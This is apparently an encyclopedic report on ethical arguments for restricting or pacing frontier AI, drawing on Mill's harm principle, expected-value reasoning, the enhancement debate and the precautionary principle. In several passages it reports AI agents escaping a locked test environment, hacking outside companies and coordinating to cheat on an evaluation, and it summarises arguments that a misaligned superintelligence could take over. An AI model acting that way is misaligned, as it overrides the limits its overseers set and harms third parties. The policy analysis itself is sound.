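# Precautionary and harm-benefit arguments for restricting frontier AI development

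## What would be restricted, and on what grounds

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems at a given time and the research that produces the next ones. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these systems by training very large models on text, computer code and other data. A single model can write software, answer medical questions or work on mathematics problems. The research may lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. The research may also injure or kill third parties, people who neither conduct it nor agreed to it. Philosophers, lawyers and the companies disagree about whether that danger justifies limiting research that many people expect to bring large benefits.

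Lawmakers who want to regulate frontier AI have to define it, even though the frontier keeps moving. A 2025 California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A state department must reconsider the definition every year from 2027.

The harms that people fear fall roughly into three groups. The first is misuse, in which someone uses a system to attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. The second is loss of control, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend and evades their attempts to stop it. Both appear in California's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. The third, gradual erosion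 of human control, would fall outside that definition because it need not involve any incident. People and institutions hand over one decision after another, each time because the machine does the job better or more cheaply, until nobody can take the decisions back.

Loss of control already has a small precedent. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet. The incident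 is good evidence that agents can behave this way, though the scale of a future disaster remains a forecast.

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. California's legislators list medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science among the benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also argues that well-built systems are likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. His company, Anthropic, sells the technology, and Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it was winning the commercial race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. His stake doesn't make his hopes or proposals false, but it is a reason to check them against other evidence.

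### What could be limited, and how

"Stop AI" could refer to at least four stages of the work. Research is the search for new methods, through ideas and experiments. Training is the long computation that turns a method and a large amount of data into a working model. Because training takes a great deal of hardware, legislators can define a threshold by counting operations. The third stage is internal use, when the company's own staff use the finished model, and the fourth is release to customers or the public.

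Outsiders most easily overlook internal use, which Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. The system is already doing valuable work, often with fewer safeguards than customers would meet. Companies commonly give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model read private code or launch training runs. A model with that access can help build its successor. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the most advanced future systems will all be used first inside the companies that develop them, so a rule that applies only at release would come late. Kwon and Casper found this weakness in a 2025 federal bill, which allowed enforcement only after a company released a system externally. California's statute does cover internal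 use, and large developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks it creates, but legislators left the key word "extensively" undefined. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July, so a limit on releases would not have covered them.

In this report, a restriction is any limit on developing frontier AI, from a short delay before a release to an open-ended ban on research. The main forms differ in how they end. A ban has no planned end. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) calls for a ban on superintelligence, which would leave weaker systems lawful. A temporary pause lasts until a set date or until a condition is met. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July break-in had forced the company to pause its model training. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were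 new, tied a pause to dangerous results in tests of a model's abilities. Earlier calls for a moratorium had named no such trigger. The proposal cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent of whom agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey is small and old, and respondents did not have to define "sufficiently".

A slower pace lets work continue with more time between steps. Amodei insists that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Anthropic's first measures limit internal use, with a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one, and training, with a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next model.

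Finally, licensing makes permission to train or release a system depend on conditions. An authority grants licences and can refuse or withdraw them. The conditions can be lenient or strict, and if no applicant can meet them, the licence requirement amounts to a ban.

People disagree about whether slowing AI development is a milder version of stopping it or fails to achieve what stopping is for. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) imagines a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing to 50 does not avert the danger and that the driver has to stop. The comparison is persuasive if the driver learns nothing on the way. Amodei thinks developers can now learn. He saw little sense in the pause proposed in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone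 much about the dangers of strong ones, but he calls current models an almost endless source of insight. So the disagreement is largely about what people would do with the extra time, and whether they could do it while development continues.

All of this is a current political issue in late 2026. In July, employees of the leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei followed with his own calls in September and November. Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the employees wanted the option of slowing down and did not ask for an immediate change of pace.

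### The harm principle

Liberal political thought presumes that people may do as they choose, so those who want to restrict a voluntary activity owe a reason. The least controversial reason is that the activity harms somebody else. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the classic statement of this principle, that society may rightfully use power over someone against his will only "to prevent harm to others". Mill gives the example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If the bridge is merely dangerous and the man knows it, others may warn him but should not hold him back, since the risk is his own to judge. That freedom does not extend to putting strangers on the bridge. AI developers expose people all over the world to whatever risks their systems carry, so under Mill's principle society may step in.

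Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, shows that writers use "the harm principle" to mean several different principles. Mill's version permits coercion only if its purpose is to prevent harm to others, and even then the coercion may be wrong on other grounds. Joel Feinberg, in *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* (first volume 1984), treats preventing harm to others as a reason that always counts in favour of a criminal prohibition, though other reasons may outweigh it. On Mill's version, one can object to a restriction on AI because its real purpose is to shield the leading companies from competitors, however dangerous the technology may be. On Feinberg's, the danger counts in favour of the restriction whatever its sponsors want, and has to be weighed against the reasons on the other side, including the harm that prohibition does. Edwards mentions the damage to the people whom the state punishes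 and to their families, and the lawful projects that people give up for fear of coming too close to the forbidden one.

Mill warned that his harm principle does not justify interference whenever someone is harmed. A person who wins a competitive examination or succeeds in an overcrowded profession gains from the losses of others, and Mill thought society should intervene only if the winner used force, fraud or treachery. This limit bears on economic disruption, one of the harms in Amodei's list. A translator who loses her customers to a language model has suffered a real injury, but Mill thought people must put up with such injuries from human rivals. His allowance for competition does not cover the death of a person in an epidemic that someone engineered with a model's help. The case for restriction on grounds of harm is therefore much stronger for physical catastrophe than for lost income,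 though there may be other arguments for protecting workers.

The sale of poisons is Mill's closest case to AI. He reasoned that the state would be right to prohibit the manufacture of poison if people bought it only to commit murder. But poisons also have innocent and useful purposes, and a restriction affects both kinds of buyer. He therefore looked for measures that would hinder murderers and hardly trouble anyone else: a warning label, and a register in which the seller records the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. He rejected a general requirement for a doctor's certificate because it would be too expensive and sometimes impossible to meet. Such registers have an obvious use against the misuse of AI. They do much less against loss of control, because they work by deterring people who fear detection, and there may be no culprit among the customers if control is lost.

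Nearly every useful activity puts other people at risk. Drivers kill pedestrians, and factories pollute the air. The legal scholar Barbara Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, concludes that harm to others cannot distinguish acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, since both can end in harm. Nobody would want to abolish all useful conduct that carries some irreducible danger, so a theory of permissible risk must specify which risks are acceptable. Many philosophers answer that conduct is wrong when it harms others and also breaches a duty of care. Fried replies that they either leave the duty unexplained or end up defining it by weighing costs against benefits. Her opponents object that such weighing adds up gains and losses across different people, as if one person's gain could cancel another's death. She takes the objection seriously but finds no workable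 alternative in their work.

Fried also separates the question of what risks the state should allow from the question of who should pay when things go wrong. A company that compensated every victim in full might still have done something the state should have prohibited. She defines an act to include its precautions, so driving at 50 miles an hour and driving at 65 are different acts. Her subject is accident law, but the definition suits AI well. "Developing frontier AI" is too broad a description to permit or forbid, because training a model with outside inspectors present is a different act from training the same model in secret.

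### Risk, uncertainty and expected value

If the harm principle leads to weighing harms against benefits, we need to know how likely each is. Decision theorists speak of risk when the relevant probabilities are known, and of uncertainty when they are unknown or only partly known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) adds that the only clear cases of risk are textbook ones, such as dice and coins that everyone takes to be fair. Other cases approximate risk more or less closely. Engineers can treat the failure rate of a familiar component as known because they have long records of its use. For a new type of component, they have only expert estimates, which they must keep revising. A superintelligent system would be like the new component, with no record of use.

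The standard way to combine probabilities with stakes is expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A hypothetical project with a 99 per cent chance of saving 500 lives and a 1 per cent chance of killing 10,000 bystanders has an expected value of 0.99 × 500 − 0.01 × 10,000, a gain of 395 lives. If the chance of disaster were 5 per cent, the expected value would be 475 − 500, a loss of 25 lives. The project breaks even at a probability of about 4.8 per cent. If the best experts can say only that the chance is between 1 and 10 per cent, the expected value could be anywhere from a gain of 395 lives to a loss of 550, and the calculation can't determine whether the project should go ahead.

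This uncertainty also raises the question of how much evidence is enough to justify action. Scientists demand strong evidence before accepting a new claim because their priority is to avoid reporting effects that do not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the contrasting example of an airline that suspects a serious engine defect, where it is better to delay the flight and find the engine sound than to take off with one that fails. Precautionary principles apply the same reasoning to public policy, calling for action against serious dangers before the proof is complete. The reasoning is harder to apply to a technology that might cure diseases, because a long delay could do far more harm than a late flight.

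Amodei objects to describing AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the probability of disaster depends on how people build and govern the systems. Suppose that, in the invented project, a delay for extra tests would cut the chance of disaster from 5 per cent to 2, but would also cut the number of lives to be saved from 500 to 450 because some patients die waiting. The expected value would go from a loss of 25 lives to a gain of 241. A restriction can therefore be justified even when an outright ban is not, provided that the delay does lower the risk.

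Harm-benefit arguments also depend on whose lives are counted. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose; in practice, writers who model the timing of AI often take this to mean people now alive. An impersonal view also counts people who would exist only if we make a certain choice. The two views give similar answers for most policies, but they differ over an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction in a world of 8 billion people, the expected loss on the person-affecting view is 80 million lives. If another 100 billion people would otherwise have been born, an impersonal view that gives every life equal weight puts the expected loss at 1.08 billion. The views also differ over delay. A lost decade is an enormous loss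 to a patient who will die before the cure arrives, and to anyone who counts only the living, but it may look small beside the whole human future. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to delay AI development.

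## Harms to others in the ethics of human enhancement

Like AI, human enhancement raises capacities, and philosophers were arguing about whether to limit it long before frontier AI became a political issue. Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise the capacities of healthy people above their present level. Athletes who take steroids and students who take stimulants before an exam already practise it, and genetic changes that improve memory or slow ageing may come later. The debate is the most developed model for an argument about restricting AI, because its participants have had to work out what someone must show to justify prohibition when a technology could both harm and benefit people who never use it.

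Mill's presumption of liberty puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict enhancement. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), the memory of twentieth-century eugenics shifts that burden to advocates, who have to show how their proposals differ from earlier attempts to "breed better people" by controlling reproduction. The entry also explains why regulators can't simply ban a list of enhancement technologies. An operation that strengthens a cyclist's ankle is treatment if she has injured it and enhancement if she only wants to win more races, so developers can nearly always point to a medical use.

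### Should institutions treat enhancement as legitimate?

In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), the philosopher Allen Buchanan asks whether a reasonably liberal and democratic society may embark on "the enhancement enterprise". He thinks that it may, and that its institutions should treat enhancement as legitimate. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (Douglas 2015) explains that this means political institutions should give individuals and organisations considerable freedom to develop and use enhancements, spend significant public money on the research, and promote both public debate about enhancement and sound policies on its use. A government can do all of this and still ban a particular drug. But a government that permits enhancement and refuses to fund the research does not treat it as legitimate in Buchanan's sense, so someone can oppose his position without wanting enhancement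 banned.

Buchanan expects the most widespread enhancements to be those that make people more productive. If he is right, one person's improvement need not make another worse off, and a society that does without enhancement may lose a great deal. He suggests that the state may want to support enhancement for the same reason it supports education. This doesn't commit him to every enhancement. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Five Features of the Enhancement Debate* (2011) explains that hardly anyone is "pro-enhancement" without qualification, and that the critics' real opponents are "anti-anti-enhancement", meaning that they think enhancement is sometimes permissible.

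In *Beyond Humanity?*, a review of Buchanan's book, Jotterand (2011) objects that Buchanan's question leaves out people in other societies. He argues that enhancement in one liberal society would affect the whole species, and compares it to nuclear weapons, which change the position of every country when one country builds them. People in other societies would live with the results of a decision they had no part in making.

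Buchanan's main targets are Michael Sandel, Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama. In *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) argues that the problem with enhancement is a "drive to mastery", a wish to remake human nature to suit our purposes, which he thinks may destroy our appreciation of talents as gifts. He sets aside several objections based on unfairness or harm. One is that if some parents buy growth hormone for healthy children, other children become shorter relative to the norm. Their parents may then buy it too, and everyone could end up worse off. Sandel calls this arms-race objection "not decisive on its own", since the state could subsidise the treatment for the poor and tax the buyers to compensate everyone else.

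Kass (2003) likewise treats safety, unfairness and coercion as obvious objections that do not reach the heart of the matter, although he thinks coercion comes closest. He is more disturbed by the use of technology to alter the normal workings of body and mind. In *Transhumanism*, Fukuyama (2004) fears that enhancement would threaten equal rights by modifying the essence that he believes all humans share and those rights rest on.

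Buchanan notes that none of the three critics weighs these worries against the possible benefits. He thinks the most charitable explanation is that they believe they have conclusive reasons. Douglas defines a conclusive reason as one that so obviously outweighs everything on the other side that we can tell before weighing anything. A doctor who learns that a patient has a deadly allergy to penicillin doesn't need to ask how well it would treat the infection. Buchanan argues that the critics have no such reason. Evolution never aimed at an ideal human being, so a trait's being natural doesn't show that we should keep it. Gratitude for nature's gifts is no better guide, as Kass himself recognises when he points out that they include smallpox and malaria.

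The charge isn't entirely fair to the critics. Philosophical Disquisitions quotes a passage from Sandel's later book in which he denies that the desire for mastery is "a sin no good result could possibly outweigh". Crooked Timber's *The Case Against Perfection* (2007) observes that Sandel also does not explicitly advocate a prohibition. Fukuyama (2002), in *Our Posthuman Future*, conceded that biotechnology's good and bad effects come together, and he wanted regulation to steer it towards therapy and away from redesigning people. Buchanan's description therefore fits the way the critics argue better than it fits their stated conclusions. Douglas acknowledges that the critics have not been entirely clear, and he examines whether a better argument could support the strong reading.

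### Five ways of harming other people

Douglas thinks the better argument against enhancement appeals to harm to others. Unnaturalness is an objection to the means of enhancement, and mastery is an objection to the motive. The fear that people will lose their authentic selves or their human nature concerns, at most, harm to those who choose to be enhanced. None of these complaints clearly identifies an injury to anybody else. An argument from harm to others fits Mill's principle, so liberals can accept it without giving up a basic commitment. Critics of enhancement had mentioned such harms here and there, but Douglas knew of nobody who had assembled them into a systematic argument that there are conclusive reasons against enhancement. He describes five ways such harms could arise.

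The simplest way human enhancement can harm others is through deliberate harmful use. The US Air Force allows sleep-deprived pilots to take modafinil, a drug that may help them keep functioning. Armed forces usually aim to injure their opponents, so a drug that makes pilots more effective will tend to increase the harm they do.

Enhancement can also put other people at a competitive disadvantage. An athlete who takes a performance-enhancing drug makes it harder for her rivals to win, and a student who takes a cognitive drug before an exam may push other candidates down the ranking. Critics of enhancement probably mention this harm more often than any other.

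Competition puts pressure on people to enhance themselves. In Kass's example, a footballer who faces defensive linemen on steroids risks serious injury if he doesn't take them too. Kass also imagines that once most children take memory drugs, parents who refuse them may appear neglectful. Nobody forces the footballer or the parents to use the drugs, but their choice is less free than it was. Fukuyama shares this worry and asks whether anyone can hold back once some people move ahead. Douglas adds that a government might make enhancement compulsory if it saw enhanced workers producing far more than others, just as a belief in the economic value of primary education helped make schooling compulsory.

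Enhancement could also weaken the feelings that keep people from hurting one another. Douglas imagines a drug that helps soldiers forget what they have done, so that they can commit atrocities repeatedly without suffering post-traumatic stress. A ruthless businessman might suppress his own altruism to become more efficient. Enhancement might also weaken these feelings unintentionally, if enhanced people became too different from other people to sympathise with them.

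The fifth harm is the least familiar, because it would be a change in what people may permissibly do to the unenhanced. Most of us think that adults may exclude children from voting and may run a democracy that some people with cognitive disabilities cannot understand. By the same reasoning, if greatly enhanced people could cooperate politically in ways far beyond the rest of us, they might have the right to set up institutions in which ordinary people could take no effective part. Ordinary people would then be more liable to permissible harm, and Douglas suggests that this increased liability might itself be a harm.

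### From harm to prohibition

These harms do not yet make a case against treating enhancement as legitimate. Some enhancements may hurt nobody, and Buchanan's position allows a government to ban those that do. We may also have no reason to avoid some harms. Douglas imagines Jane, a student who can't afford the latest textbook that all her classmates own. She takes a cognitive drug that they don't and does better at their expense. Her classmates plausibly already had an unfair advantage, so it isn't obvious that Jane has any reason to avoid harming them in this way.

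Douglas then supposes, for the sake of argument, either that every enhancement harms others in ways we have reason to avoid, or that many do and no regulation could stop those while letting the rest through. In the second case, a society would have to accept or reject all enhancements together. Douglas (2013), in *Enhancement, Biomedical*, records two practical replies to people who would then reject them all. A cautiously permissive society might be better able to prevent the worst enhancements. A ban might also drive the practice underground, where it would be less safe without proper monitoring.

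Even if every enhancement did some harm, enhancement would also have benefits, and people who never enhance themselves would share in them. A more productive population could lower prices and speed up science, which might help with pandemics and climate change. Written language and schools also harmed some people, but few people think our ancestors should have done without them. Anyone who claims the case against enhancement is conclusive therefore has to explain why the benefits cannot justify it.

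Douglas considers three arguments for that conclusion. The first relies on the strong precautionary principle, which forbids any policy that carries a serious risk, whatever its expected benefits. He rejects it because refusing to legitimate enhancement would also carry serious risks. An opponent could instead argue that the harms are injustices and so carry a different, greater kind of moral weight than the benefits, but Douglas finds considerations of justice on both sides.

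The last argument is simply that the harms of enhancement will outweigh its benefits. Douglas suspects that this is the most promising argument against enhancement. To make it conclusive, an opponent would have to establish that enhancement will obviously do more harm than good, and that this settles the matter. Douglas denies that it is obvious. If we tried to predict the harms and benefits and weigh them, we might find that the harms were greater, but a conclusive reason is supposed to be clear before any weighing. It is hard to see how anyone could be justified in believing that the harms outweigh the benefits without weighing them.

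Douglas allows that past experience could provide a shortcut. If earlier enhancements had clearly and overwhelmingly done harm, we would have strong reason to expect the same of new ones, and perhaps the answer would be obvious. Computers, telephones and the internet raise human abilities without changing anyone's biology, and so, in a looser sense, do schools and universities. The view that these have done more harm than good is highly contentious. The record therefore gives only weak and uncertain support to the prediction that biomedical enhancement will be harmful on balance, which is not enough to make the prediction obviously correct. Douglas gives the same answer to an opponent who counts only injustices, because there is no clear record of past enhancements causing more injustice than they prevented or corrected.

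Douglas has not shown that enhancement is safe, or that governments should pay for it. He accepts that harm to others may turn out to be a decisive reason against it, and complains only that opponents have not yet weighed that harm against the reasons in favor. A legislator needs a good reason for a law, not an obvious one, but still has to find out whether the reasons on the other side are better, as Douglas argues.

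### Extinction as a conclusive reason

Douglas wrote about drugs and other biomedical interventions, so applying his test to AI is original analysis. Most arguments for restricting AI would fail the test, though their supporters never meant them to pass it. Amodei wants to slow a technology that he expects to cure most major diseases, and California's legislators listed the benefits of AI in the same statute that regulates its catastrophic risks, so both already weigh benefits against risks. Past experience doesn't make the answer obvious. Douglas counts computers among earlier enhancements, and their record is not clearly bad, but it is a poor guide to a superintelligence that could act against the people who built it.

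Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come closest to claiming conclusive reasons. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They mean the title literally, but limit the claim to superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, reports that Yudkowsky puts the chance of disaster at more than 99 per cent.

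*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), whose co-authors include Yudkowsky and Soares, gives a shorter version of the reasoning. It first argues that AI will not stop at the human level, citing the board game Go, where programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. It then argues that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, that these are very likely to be the wrong ones, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. It concludes that with anything like the field's present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

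This argument has the form Douglas asks for. If superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone, we do not need to estimate how many diseases it might cure, because no patient would live to receive the treatment. The argument keeps this form even though it has several steps and many people dispute them. A conclusive reason must be obviously decisive before we weigh it against the benefits, but we may need a long argument to establish the facts behind it. The doctor may need several tests to confirm the allergy, but once she has the result she does not need to weigh the treatment's benefits.

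Whether superintelligence is worth building therefore depends heavily on the probability, *p*, that it kills everyone. Suppose that it otherwise brings some large benefit, and that if nobody builds it, things stay as they are. Building it then has a positive expected value only if the benefit is more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times as large as the loss. At 99 per cent, the benefit must be more than 99 times as large as the loss of every human life, and most people would reject that gamble without studying the medical forecasts. At 50 per cent the benefit must exceed the loss, at 10 per cent a ninth of it, and at 5 per cent a nineteenth.

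At lower probabilities of extinction, we have to answer questions that we could ignore when it was nearly certain: how good the benefits would be, who would receive them, whether the loss includes the people who would otherwise have been born, and what would happen to humanity without superintelligence, since things would not stay as they are. The answer may still be that nobody should build superintelligence. A 5 per cent chance of killing everyone is an enormous risk, and most people would want a very good reason before accepting it. We have to weigh the benefits against the risk to decide whether such a reason exists.

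Many people who are worried about AI give estimates well below 99 per cent. Shariatmadari cites a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which the median probability of "extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction" was 5 per cent, and 9 per cent among respondents who had thought a lot about the question. The survey predates the AI agents of the past two years, and its respondents might well answer differently today. More recent warnings, though serious, also imply a substantial chance of survival. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports an estimate for the next ten years that a safety researcher gave when leaving Anthropic. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, who sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of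 control in the very near term.

Bensinger and colleagues quote two figures from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field. He called a 10 per cent chance of extinction within 20 years a reasonable number to give to governments, but also said he actually thought the risk was above 50 per cent. Someone who believes the higher figure may weigh the harms and benefits quickly, because the benefits would have to be extraordinary to justify even odds of killing everyone. An opponent can still reply to that person by arguing about the benefits, but cannot reply to Yudkowsky in that way.

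To lower Yudkowsky's estimate, a critic has to attack the steps that lead to it. Lawfare's review of the book identifies three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled: how hard alignment is (making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend), whether an AI with the wrong aims would win if it tried to take over from humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. If a reader gives the pessimistic answer to each question a 90 per cent chance and treats the three as independent, her overall probability of disaster is about 73 per cent. To reach 99 per cent, she would have to be about 99.7 per cent sure of each answer. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they are that sure, and the three questions may not be independent. Still, a fairly small doubt at each step can turn near-certainty into a probability that has to be weighed.

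Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, review events since the book came out. In their account, OpenAI's agents began to break loose in May 2026, two months before the July break-ins, and swarms of them coordinated to cheat on tasks and gain access to the internet. This behavior is good evidence of unintended aims but weaker evidence that a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, because the agents were far less capable than the systems the book describes and developers may learn from such failures before building anything stronger.

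Even a reader who accepts the whole argument has conclusive reasons only against building superintelligence with present methods. She would still have to weigh the harms and benefits of weaker systems, which may help doctors and biologists without threatening everyone's life. She would also have to consider where a prohibition applied, because if any group anywhere could cause the disaster, a ban in one country would leave the danger in place. A reader who puts the chance of extinction at 5 or 10 per cent, but wants to prohibit superintelligence without weighing its benefits, would need a rule like the strong precautionary principle, which forbids serious risks whatever the benefits.

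## The precautionary principle and the charge that it forbids everything

Environmental policy already has a rule of roughly that kind, the precautionary principle, which advises governments that it is "better safe than sorry." Much of its appeal comes from regret over past delays. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger while the link to lung disease was unproven, and the proof often came too late to prevent the damage.

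### From West Germany to Rio, Wingspread and Brussels

The principle appeared in Sweden and West Germany in the late 1960s, and by the mid-1970s a forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, was the basis of West German environmental policy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that at least fourteen international documents contain some form of it. The United Nations declared in the World Charter for Nature (1982) that where "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". In 1987, governments meeting in London accepted that they might have to limit the most dangerous pollutants in the North Sea before scientists had clear evidence of a causal link.

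The most quoted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. A more demanding version, printed in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), came from a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators. It calls for precaution whenever an activity threatens any harm to health or the environment, places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public", and asks decision-makers to examine every alternative, including doing nothing.

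The European Union's treaty named the principle without defining it, so the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set out how officials should use it. They begin with a scientific evaluation. If the risk remains uncertain, they may act, but their measures must be proportionate. They must also compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and review the measures as the science develops. Responses range from funding more research to a total ban, which the Commission thinks may sometimes be the only option.

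All these formulas share a structure that the philosopher Neil Manson described in 2002. Each has a level of harm, a level of evidence that the activity might cause it, and a required response (Turner and Hartzell, 2004, *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*). In the Rio formula, the harm is serious or irreversible damage, the evidence may fall short of full certainty, and the response is a cost-effective measure. A 1994 conference on Europe's seas chose much stricter terms, under which "even a small amount of doubt" about safety is sufficient to stop the activity if the worst case is serious enough.

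A change to any one part can change the policy completely. The Commission tells officials to consider the views of a scientific minority if it is credible and reputable. Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about extinction would count by that standard even if most of his colleagues disagreed, whereas a government that waited for a consensus could ignore them. Turner and Hartzell point out that the response can vary just as widely, because a "precautionary measure" might mean giving up the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting the damage, or arranging in advance to repair it. An AI company could stop training, test its models more thoroughly, keep them off the open internet, or pay into a compensation fund, though the fund would be useless after an extinction. The Wingspread formula does not specify which of these the company should choose.

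### Four versions of the principle

Douglas distinguishes four versions of the principle. Applying them to AI is original analysis.

The mildest version of the principle is that uncertainty about a risk does not justify ignoring it. A minister who accepted it could not dismiss loss of control over AI merely because nobody has proved it will happen. Sunstein considers this a truism, but a useful one, because some people do demand certainty. In one survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we were sure it was a problem. But this version requires very little. Turner and Hartzell note that someone who takes no precautions complies with the Rio formula as long as he does not give scientific uncertainty as his reason. The minister could likewise consider loss of control carefully and still decide not to restrict any company.

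Another version places the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk. European authorities already treat medicines, pesticides and food additives as dangerous until the manufacturer shows otherwise. The Commission allows officials to extend this treatment to other products case by case but refuses to make it a general rule. For AI, this version would require developers to produce evidence of safety before training or releasing a model, which seems reasonable, since they know most about their own systems.

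The effect of making developers bear the burden of proof depends on what they have to prove, as the philosopher Steve Clarke (2009) shows in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*. If a developer only has to present evidence that the expected benefits exceed the expected costs, the rule is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with the developer doing the work. If it has to establish that its model carries no risk of serious harm, no developer could succeed, and the rule is a ban. Douglas adds that once we know an activity brings both risks and benefits, a rule about who must prove what does not tell us how to respond to them.

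Under the strong precautionary principle, governments must stop frontier AI if it carries a serious risk of killing a great many people, whatever its benefits. Of the principle's four versions, only this one gives opponents of AI a reason not to weigh its harms against its benefits.

The last version is a compromise in which we weigh risks against benefits but give the risks extra weight. A government following it could accept some dangers for the sake of large benefits, but it would restrict AI more readily than one that simply compared expected gains with expected losses.

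### When every option is dangerous

Douglas rejects the strong principle on the grounds that refusing a policy also carries risks. This reason comes from an objection that Manson and Sunstein had made in different forms.

Suppose a government has to choose between continuing AI development and halting it. In this invented example, if development continues, there is a 2 per cent chance that AI causes a disaster that kills 100 million people. If it halts, there is a 10 per cent chance that a pandemic kills 100 million people whom AI-designed vaccines would have saved. Both risks are serious by any standard, but the expected loss is 2 million lives if development continues and 10 million if it halts.

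A government might apply the strong principle only to the proposal in front of it. If the proposal is to continue development, the principle forbids it, and the government, out of caution, chooses to halt, the option with five times the expected deaths. If the proposal is to halt, the principle forbids that, and development continues. The result depends on which option people happen to regard as the proposal. If the probabilities were exchanged, a government that looked only at the risks of continuing would make the safer choice, but only by luck, because it would not have examined the risks of halting.

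If the principle is applied to every option, which is the obvious remedy, it forbids them all. Continuing and halting both carry a serious risk, so the principle forbids both, yet the government has to do one or the other. It would also forbid slowing down, because a pace that halved both probabilities would still leave a 1 per cent chance of the AI disaster and a 5 per cent chance of the unchecked pandemic. This is why Sunstein calls the principle paralysing. He objects that it "leads in no direction at all", rather than that it leads in a bad one.

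Manson and Sunstein rely on different kinds of risk. Manson criticizes a rule that requires action whenever a catastrophe is even possible. In his example, the United States cuts its carbon emissions to prevent a climate catastrophe, but the cuts might cause a depression, then chaos and finally a dictatorship. He compares the rule to Pascal's wager, the argument that the mere possibility of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. Critics reply that a different god might punish that belief. Someone could similarly object that policing a worldwide halt to AI development might require so much surveillance that it ends in tyranny. Defenders of precaution can avoid this form of the objection by requiring some evidence of a danger before counting it.

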